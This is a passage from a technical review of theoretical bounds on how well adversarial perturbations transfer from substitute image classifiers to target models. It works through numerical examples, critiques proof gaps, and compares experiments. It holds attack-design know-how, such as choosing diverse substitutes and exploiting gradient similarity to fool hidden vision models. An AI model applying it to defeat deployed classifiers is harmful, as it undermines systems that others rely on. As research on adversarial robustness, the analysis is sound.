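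Wang and Farnia's experiments meet some of these standards. They exclude images that the target already gets wrong, and dividing by the success rate of a direct attack would not change the comparison between two substitutes against the same target. However, their Euclidean budget of 1.5 allows a perturbation as large as changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 7/255, and all their attacks are untargeted. Using the same budget for every substitute does not entirely solve the problem, because a perturbation concentrated on the object may damage the image more than one of equal length spread over the background. This could explain some of the increase in transfer after regularisation.

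The experiments behind the competing explanations vary in strictness. Gubri and colleagues compared early stopping and SAM using a budget of 4/255. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking of ordinary training, augmentation and SAM for small untargeted attacks and for targeted ones. Awad and colleagues used only untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, so general damage to the images could account for more of their result.

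## Bounds on transfer from the substitute to a different model

Wang and Farnia's theorem does not cover how much weaker an attack becomes on a different model. Other bounds cover this directly, and some of them use the same statistical tools but swap the roles of images and networks.

### One image and a sample of networks

In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who computes one perturbation on several substitutes at once. They fix an image with label y and treat a network's weights θ as a random draw from a distribution of possible training outcomes. The attacker's N substitutes are draws from this distribution, and the target is another.

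Each perturbed version z of the image has an average loss on the substitutes and an expected loss over all networks:

L_E(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θᵢ; z), y)

L_P(z) = E[ℓ(f(θ; z), y)]

The attacker picks the z within the budget that maximises L_E. The best choice, z\*, would maximise L_P, which the attacker cannot compute. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error as the difference in expected loss:

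TE(z) = L_P(z\*) − L_P(z)

Ozdaglar and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of shortfall. It can be small even for a weak attack. If the budget is so tight that even z\* fools almost no network, every permitted perturbation has a small shortfall.

The first step of the proof uses the attacker's choice. Since z maximises L_E, L_E(z) is at least L_E(z\*), and therefore

TE(z) ≤ [L_P(z\*) − L_E(z\*)] + [L_E(z) − L_P(z)]

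In this hypothetical example, the attacker has overfitted to the substitutes:

| Perturbed image | Average loss on the substitutes | Expected loss over all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's choice z | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Best choice z\* | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The transferability error is 0.10, and the right-hand side is −0.15 + 0.30 = 0.15. If the attacker's algorithm doesn't reach the maximum of L_E, the bound increases by the shortfall.

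### Vulnerability and diversity

For the squared loss, (f(θ; z) − y)², Yao and colleagues split the expected loss into two parts. With f̄(z) as the average output of all networks in the distribution,

L_P(z) = (f̄(z) − y)² + Var f(θ; z)

They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Subtracting both from L_P(z\*) gives the transferability error, so for a given image and budget, the error falls when either part rises. They conclude that attackers should choose substitutes that are strong and diverse, but note that the two aims can conflict.

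The identity is correct, but it gives only weak support for this advice. The variance in it covers all networks in the distribution, and an attacker who collects more varied substitutes does not make the targets more varied. A higher squared loss also need not mean that more networks are wrong. Suppose that the label is +1, that a network predicts the sign of its output, and that the distribution contains two equally likely networks:

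| Outputs of the two networks | Vulnerability | Diversity | Expected loss | Networks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 |
| −1.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |

The second perturbation has the higher expected loss because of its diversity, but it fools only half as many networks.

Attack designers also disagree about diversity. Yao and colleagues cite several methods that make the substitutes more varied and others that reduce the variance of their gradients, both to improve transfer.

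### The bound from N networks

The main theorem measures how easily an attacker could overfit to the substitutes. It uses a Rademacher complexity in which the random signs belong to networks and the attacker's freedom lies in the choice of image:

R_N = E[ max over z of (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ·ℓ(f(θᵢ; z), y) ]

If some image can fool any chosen subset of the substitutes and leave the others correct, R_N is large, and fooling all N of them is weak evidence about the next network. For losses between 0 and 1, and with the theorem's free parameter α set to 2, the bound is

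TE(z) ≤ 4·R_N + √( (36/N) · log(4√2·√H / ω) )

with probability at least 1 − ω. H is a Hellinger integral, which measures the dependence between the substitutes. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.

Even for independent substitutes, the second term is about 3.1 when ω = 0.05 and N = 18 networks, although the error cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 at 171 networks and reaches 0.1 at about 17,000.

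The bound is this large partly because the proof bounds both brackets in the earlier inequality for all images at once. The best choice z\* depends only on the distribution of networks, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound the first bracket when the substitutes are independent. The standard Rademacher theorem then bounds the second. This replaces 4·R_N with 2·R_N and lowers the remaining terms to about 1.4 at N = 18 and 0.1 at about 3,400 networks.

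Yao and colleagues also bound R_N by a formula with the input length, the depth and the weight norms in the numerator and √N in the denominator. For networks with two orthogonal 500 × 500 layers and a single output whose weights have length 1, the formula gives about 10,700 when inputs have length 30 and N = 18, but R_N cannot exceed 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1. The formula's proof also has a gap, because it repeatedly applies a lemma in which one weight matrix multiplies every term of a sum, but each substitute has its own matrices. The main theorem does not depend on this formula.

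A second theorem by Yao and colleagues replaces R_N with the mutual information I between the substitutes and the perturbed image, which measures how much information the image contains about the networks used to make it. If the N substitutes are independent, the average difference between L_P and L_E is at most √(I/(2N)). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 4/255 allows each at most nine levels. I is therefore at most 3,072 · log 9, or about 6,750, and the bound at N = 18 could be as high as 13.7. If the attacker instead picks one of 1,000 patterns fixed in advance, I is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the bound falls to 0.44. Restricting the search reduces overfitting but may exclude the best perturbations.

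Testing on fresh networks gives a much simpler guarantee, as testing on fresh images did for the gap in the data. Once the perturbed image is final, the attacker can test it on further independent networks from the same distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 networks are enough to estimate its expected loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The test does not measure how far the image falls short of z\*, but the attacker does not need that number to know whether the attack works.

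### Similar networks and dependent networks

Yao and colleagues include H because they consider it unrealistic to assume that substitutes are independent. Networks trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard images wrong. Yao and colleagues interpret a lower H as greater diversity.

However, similar models can still be independent. Throws of a loaded die are independent even if most of them show a six. Likewise, networks trained on one dataset from independent random starting weights may all make the same mistakes, but they are independent draws from the distribution that this dataset and training method produce, so H is 1 for them. Adding different architectures changes the distribution, and therefore the set of targets the bound covers, but it does not lower H.

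Real dependence between the substitutes makes the bound much worse. Suppose each network has two equally likely versions and all N substitutes are the same version. Then H = 2^(N−1), and the second term stays above 3.5 however many copies the attacker has. The bound should not improve with more copies, because they add no information about other networks.

The same example shows a gap in the published proof. One step attaches a random sign to each substitute, which is valid only if swapping a single substitute for a new draw leaves the joint distribution unchanged. With N copies of one network, the signs cancel and R_N shrinks like 1/√N, but the difference between that network and the distribution does not shrink.

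A change in the order of the steps repairs the proof. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an event with probability p under independent draws has probability at most √(p·H) under the actual joint distribution. The standard theorem for independent networks, with failure probability ω²/H, therefore gives a valid bound for dependent ones with failure probability ω. The result has the second term

√( (18/N) · log(4H/ω²) )

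The published term, written in the same form, has 32 in place of 4, so the published bound holds for α = 2 but is slightly larger than necessary.

### The experiment with 54 networks

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images). They combined six architectures (three fully connected and three convolutional) with three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay. The target was a ResNet-18.

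The first experiment used an iterated gradient attack with momentum, run for 20 steps. The success rate and the loss rose together as the attack continued. The variance between networks was about a tenth of the loss, and whether it rose or fell depended on the dataset, architecture and weight decay. Vulnerability therefore accounted for most of the expected loss, and diversity for little.

They then increased the number of substitutes in a single attack to as many as 18, and the success rate rose. This agrees with the bound's dependence on N, but the result is hard to interpret because they added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones. The target, ResNet-18, is convolutional, so the later substitutes resembled it more closely. Adding the networks in random order would separate the effect of number from the effect of resemblance.

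In another test they limited the length of each weight vector, which lowers their bound on R_N. Averaged over the six architectures, accuracy under attack was 92.1% at a limit of 0.1, 77.9% at a limit of 1 and 80.5% at a limit of 5. The attack was thus weakest where the bound on R_N was smallest. As with Wang and Farnia's theorem, a smaller complexity term does not show that the attack is stronger.

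None of these experiments measures R_N or the transferability error. At N = 18, the second term alone makes the bound vacuous, so the results could agree with the advice drawn from the theorem but could not test the bound's numerical value.

### Substitutes and targets from different distributions

The theorem requires the target to come from the same distribution as the substitutes. Yao and colleagues suggest a distribution over all networks with low error, which could include both the target and the substitutes. But an attacker who trains five convolutional networks is not sampling at random from that distribution.

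Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, use one distribution S for the substitutes and another, T, for the targets. Their loss measures the failure of the attack, so the attacker wants it to be low. If the loss is 1 when a network still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, the risk R_T(z) is the share of target networks that resist the perturbed image z. They begin with

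R_T(z) = R_S(z) + [R_T(z) − R_S(z)]

and bound the two parts separately. With probability at least 1 − ω over the choice of K independent substitutes, the result is

R_T(z) ≤ (worst average loss on the K substitutes within distance ρ of z) + D/c₁ + c₂·r + P

D measures the discrepancy between the two distributions of networks, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how D is defined. The number r is an upper bound on R_S(z). P is a PAC-Bayes term that accounts for generalising from K substitutes to the whole distribution S.

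This PAC-Bayes argument treats networks as the data and the perturbed image with noise added as the random object, whereas the usual one treats images as the data and a network as the random object. The bound involves flatness because the average loss over that noise is at most roughly the worst loss nearby. A perturbed image is in a flat region if small further changes to it hardly reduce its effect on the substitutes. In the work of Gubri and colleagues, sharpness instead concerned changes to a network's weights.

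The noise affects all d values of the image, so P grows with d. For a budget ε, and apart from a smaller logarithmic term,

P = √( [ (d/2)·log(1 + (ε²/ρ²)·(1 + √(log K/d))²) + log(K/ω) ] / (2(K − 1)) )

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. With K = 10, ε = ρ and ω = 0.05, P is about 7.9, which is vacuous because the risk lies between 0 and 1. P falls to 1 with about 570 substitutes and to 0.1 with about 59,000. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues used 200 substitutes and ImageNet images with 268,203 values each, which gives a P of about 15 if ε = ρ. Those substitutes were not independent draws either, because they came from five fine-tuning runs, with one snapshot saved after each of 40 passes through the data.

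The two radii in the formula also use different norms. The budget ε limits the change to each colour value, while ρ is a Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 55·ε. If that length replaced ε in the formula, P would rise from 7.9 to 26.

### A discrepancy that requires the target

Zheng and colleagues define D only over perturbed versions of the image whose risk on the substitute distribution is at most r. A difference between substitutes and targets on images that no attacker would use does not count. In the simplest version, for losses between 0 and 1, D is the largest value of

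|R_T(z′) − R_S(z′)|

over all such versions z′, and c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 are permitted. The resulting bound is almost a restatement of the problem. The difference between targets and substitutes at z cannot exceed the largest difference over a set that contains z.

A second version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and allows a trade-off. The attacker can choose any c₁ > 0, but c₂ must then be at least (e^c₁ − 1 − c₁)/c₁. If D = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the discrepancy terms add up to 0.34 with c₁ = 1, 0.26 with c₁ = 2 and 0.37 with c₁ = 3. A larger c₁ is useful only if the attack works very well on the substitutes, because c₂ grows with c₁ and multiplies r.

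Every version of D averages over target networks, which the attacker does not have. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and give a finite-sample bound only for the substitute part. An attacker with enough networks from the target distribution to estimate D would not need the bound, because they could test the perturbed image on those networks and measure R_T(z) directly.

The formula can still suggest which substitutes to collect. Suppose that a share p of the targets reacts to some candidate perturbation in a particular way, and that a share q of the substitutes reacts in the same way. Zheng and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler version of D is then at least

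p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.3, this minimum is 0.15 if q is 0.1 and 0.78 if q is 0.01. It becomes infinite if q is 0, so leaving out a type of network altogether hurts the attacker most.

Their experiments agree with this. They tested untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255, using substitutes of four types: convolutional networks and transformer-like networks, each with and without adversarial training. Removing one type from the substitutes had these effects on targets of the same type:

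| Type removed from the substitutes | Success with all types | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformer-like | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Adversarially trained transformer-like | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Removing half of the networks of one type made little difference, so the larger drop for ordinary convolutional targets reflects the missing type and not just having fewer substitutes. The effect for adversarially trained convolutional targets is too small to conclude much from.

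### The largest disagreement in a class

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, avoid distributions of networks. They assume only that the substitute and the target both belong to a class of classifiers that perform well on the original task. Their attacks are targeted, so an error means that a network does not give the label the attacker wants. With high probability over the sample of perturbed images,

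target's error ≤ substitute's error on the sample + largest disagreement on the sample between any two classifiers in the class + Ω

The main step is a triangle inequality. If the target does not assign the attacker's label, then either the substitute does not assign it or the two networks disagree. Suppose the substitute assigns the attacker's label to 95% of the perturbed images, and no two classifiers in the class disagree on more than 30% of them. The target's error, measured against the attacker's labels, is then at most 5% + 30% = 35%, apart from Ω.

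Ω accounts for the difference between the sampled images and the distribution. Zhao and colleagues treat it as minor and leave it out of their optimisation. But they compute perturbations with a generator trained on a sample of images. If the bound uses the same sample, Ω includes the kind of overfitting that Wang and Farnia's theorem addresses. With images that the generator was not trained on, the uncertainty in the substitute's error would be small, as it was for a fixed pair of networks.

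The largest disagreement between models in the class is a much bigger problem. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, a generator trained on ResNet-50 substitutes made an ordinary ResNet-50 give the chosen label for 98.3% of the images, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did so for only 0.85%. If the class contains both networks, the largest disagreement is at least 97%, which makes the bound almost vacuous. Excluding adversarially trained networks could make the bound smaller, but it would then not apply to an adversarially trained target, and the attacker may not know how the owner trained the target.

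Zhao and colleagues turned the disagreement term into a training method. Two substitutes learn to disagree on the perturbed images while still classifying clean images correctly, and the generator learns perturbations on which they agree. The game resembles the one by Bose and colleagues, whose answering classifier also had to perform well on clean data. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's label, with ResNet-50 substitutes:

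| Training | Target VGG-19 | Target ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed substitute | 71.3% | 78.4% |
| Two trainable substitutes, disagreement ignored | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| Two trainable substitutes, disagreement included | 92.4% | 93.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from including the disagreement, which is good evidence that disagreement is a useful training signal. The improvement does not show that the bound is small, because the bound requires an upper limit on the largest disagreement in the class, and the disagreement between two trained networks is only a lower limit.

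### Accurate classifiers and gentle attacks

Other bounds compare one substitute with one target and involve no sampling. Yang and others (2021), in *TRS*, prove one for attacks that change the distribution of images only slightly. Yao and colleagues restate it as follows. If each of two classifiers is wrong on at most a share e of clean images, and the total variation distance between clean and perturbed images is at most t, then

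share of perturbed images on which the classifiers disagree ≤ 2e + t

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. On clean images, the classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree with probability at most 2e. On the perturbed images, this probability can be higher by at most t.

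With e = 0.05 and t = 0.10, the classifiers disagree on at most 20% of the perturbed images. The same assumptions also limit the attack on the substitute. If every image has one correct label and the perturbation does not change it, the substitute's error rate can also rise by at most t, so the attack succeeds on at most e + t of the images, here 15%. Subtracting the possible disagreement gives (e + t) − (2e + t) = −e, so the bound can never guarantee that a perturbation transfers. With the same e, an attack that fools the substitute on 95% of the images needs t to be at least 0.90, and the bound then allows the classifiers to disagree on every image.

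### Similar gradients and smooth losses

Yang and others also give upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on how similar the two models' loss gradients are and how smooth the models are. Their argument uses Taylor expansions, and a version for a single image shows how the two properties interact.

Let the attacker take one step of Euclidean length ε along the substitute's loss gradient. Let s be the gradient similarity of the substitute and the target (again a cosine), let g be the length of the target's gradient, and let the target's loss be β-smooth. Then

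ε·g·s − β·ε²/2 ≤ rise in the target's loss ≤ ε·g·s + β·ε²/2

The middle of this range is the rise that a straight-line approximation predicts, and smoothness limits the error of the approximation. For g = 2 and ε = 0.5, the possible rises are:

| Gradient similarity s | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.025 to 0.225 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

A smoother target raises the lower bound on transfer and reduces the upper bound. Smoothness therefore guarantees that an attack transfers when the substitute and target have similar gradients, and that it has little effect when their gradients are dissimilar. This explains why researchers with opposite aims both use smoothness. Yang and others combine it with dissimilar gradients to reduce transfer within a group of networks, while Zhang and colleagues look for smooth substitutes with similar gradients to increase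 transfer.

Iterated attacks do not follow the initial gradient exactly. Suppose that some perturbation of length at most ε raises the substitute's loss by a. Let g_S and g_T be the gradient lengths of the substitute and the target, and β_S and β_T their smoothness constants. Rescaled to length 1, the two gradients are √(2 − 2s) apart, and so

rise in the target's loss ≥ g_T · [ (a − β_S·ε²/2)/g_S − ε·√(2 − 2s) ] − β_T·ε²/2

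The substitute's smoothness ensures that a large rise in its loss comes from moving along the initial gradient and not from curvature farther away. For example, suppose both gradients have length 2, both smoothness constants are 0.4, ε = 0.5 and a = 0.9. If s = 0.98, the target's loss rises by at least 0.60. If s = 0.8, the guaranteed rise falls to 0.17, and if s = 0.5, the bound guarantees no rise.

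Yao and colleagues write in their literature review that lower gradient similarity, s, improves transfer. This appears to be a mistake, since both lower bounds rise with s and Zhang and colleagues measured a strong positive correlation between s and transfer. An attacker cannot calculate s for a hidden target but can estimate it using stand-in networks that resemble the target.

### Whether flatter perturbations transfer better

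The bound by Zheng and colleagues favours perturbed images in flat regions, because its first term is the worst loss nearby. They present this as a theoretical basis for their earlier attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which looks for such regions. According to the summary by Yao and colleagues, *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan and others, 2024) divides transfer into the local effectiveness of a perturbation and a separate loss related to transfer, and concludes that flatness alone does not determine the result.

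The two positions partly agree. Zheng and colleagues also write that low sharpness is insufficient, which is why their bound includes D. Fan and others designed an attack that penalises the average gradient length around the perturbed image, and so favours a form of flatness. The two groups disagree about how much one can infer about the target from a flat region on the substitutes.

Flatness gives a guarantee if the target's loss is a shifted copy of the substitute's. If the shift is no longer than ρ, the target's loss at z equals the substitute's loss at some point within ρ of z, so it cannot exceed the substitute's highest loss in that region. Zheng and colleagues appeal to this intuition when they describe small changes in the loss surface. But the losses of two architectures can differ by more than a shift. The target's loss is the substitute's loss plus the difference between the two,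 and flatness in the substitute's loss does not bound that difference.

A hypothetical example with two candidate perturbations shows how the flatter one can transfer worse. The losses measure the attack's failure, and the calculation ignores the PAC-Bayes term:

| | Substitute loss | Worst substitute loss nearby | Target loss | Upper bound on target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat candidate | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
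| Sharp candidate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The largest difference between target and substitute is 0.50, so D is 0.50 for both candidates. Both upper bounds hold. The flat candidate has the smaller one, but the sharp candidate is the better attack. Minimising the bound improves a guarantee but does not always improve the attack, so Zheng and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the objection by Fan and others.

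The experiments by Zheng and colleagues also suggest that flatness is only part of the explanation. These are average success rates against ordinary convolutional targets:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain iterated gradient attack | 40.4% |
| RAP, which seeks flat regions | 45.2% |
| Attack by Fan and others | 51.2% |
| New attack, flat regions and varied substitutes | 80.3% |
| SIA, which transforms parts of the image | 82.9% |

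The new attack used 200 network snapshots, while the others used five pretrained networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining flatness with variety. SIA has no flatness term. It applies different transformations to different regions of the image during the attack, which has a similar effect to using more varied substitutes. SIA beat the new attack on ordinary transformer-like targets, by 49.2% to 42.6%, but the new attack did better on one adversarially trained target, WideResNet-50-2, by 34.3% to 23.1%.

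### How the bounds compare

The bounds differ in what they treat as random and in what they require of the target:

| Bound | What it samples | Main assumptions | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Farnia | Labelled images | Smooth substitute, penalised attack, target in a class with limited weight norms | Drop in the attack's score from sampled to new images |
| Yao and colleagues | Networks, for one fixed image | Substitutes and target from one distribution, attack maximises the average loss on the substitutes | Shortfall from the best permitted perturbation |
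| Zheng and colleagues | Networks, for one fixed image | Independent substitutes, known limit on the discrepancy between substitutes and targets | Expected failure of the attack over the target distribution |
| Zhao and colleagues | Perturbed images | Substitute and target in one class, known limit on disagreement within it | Share of images that do not receive the attacker's label from the target |
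| Yang and others, for gentle attacks | Nothing | Two accurate classifiers, perturbed images distributed almost like clean ones | Disagreement between substitute and target |
| Gradient bound for one image | Nothing | Smooth losses, known gradient similarity | Change in the target's loss |
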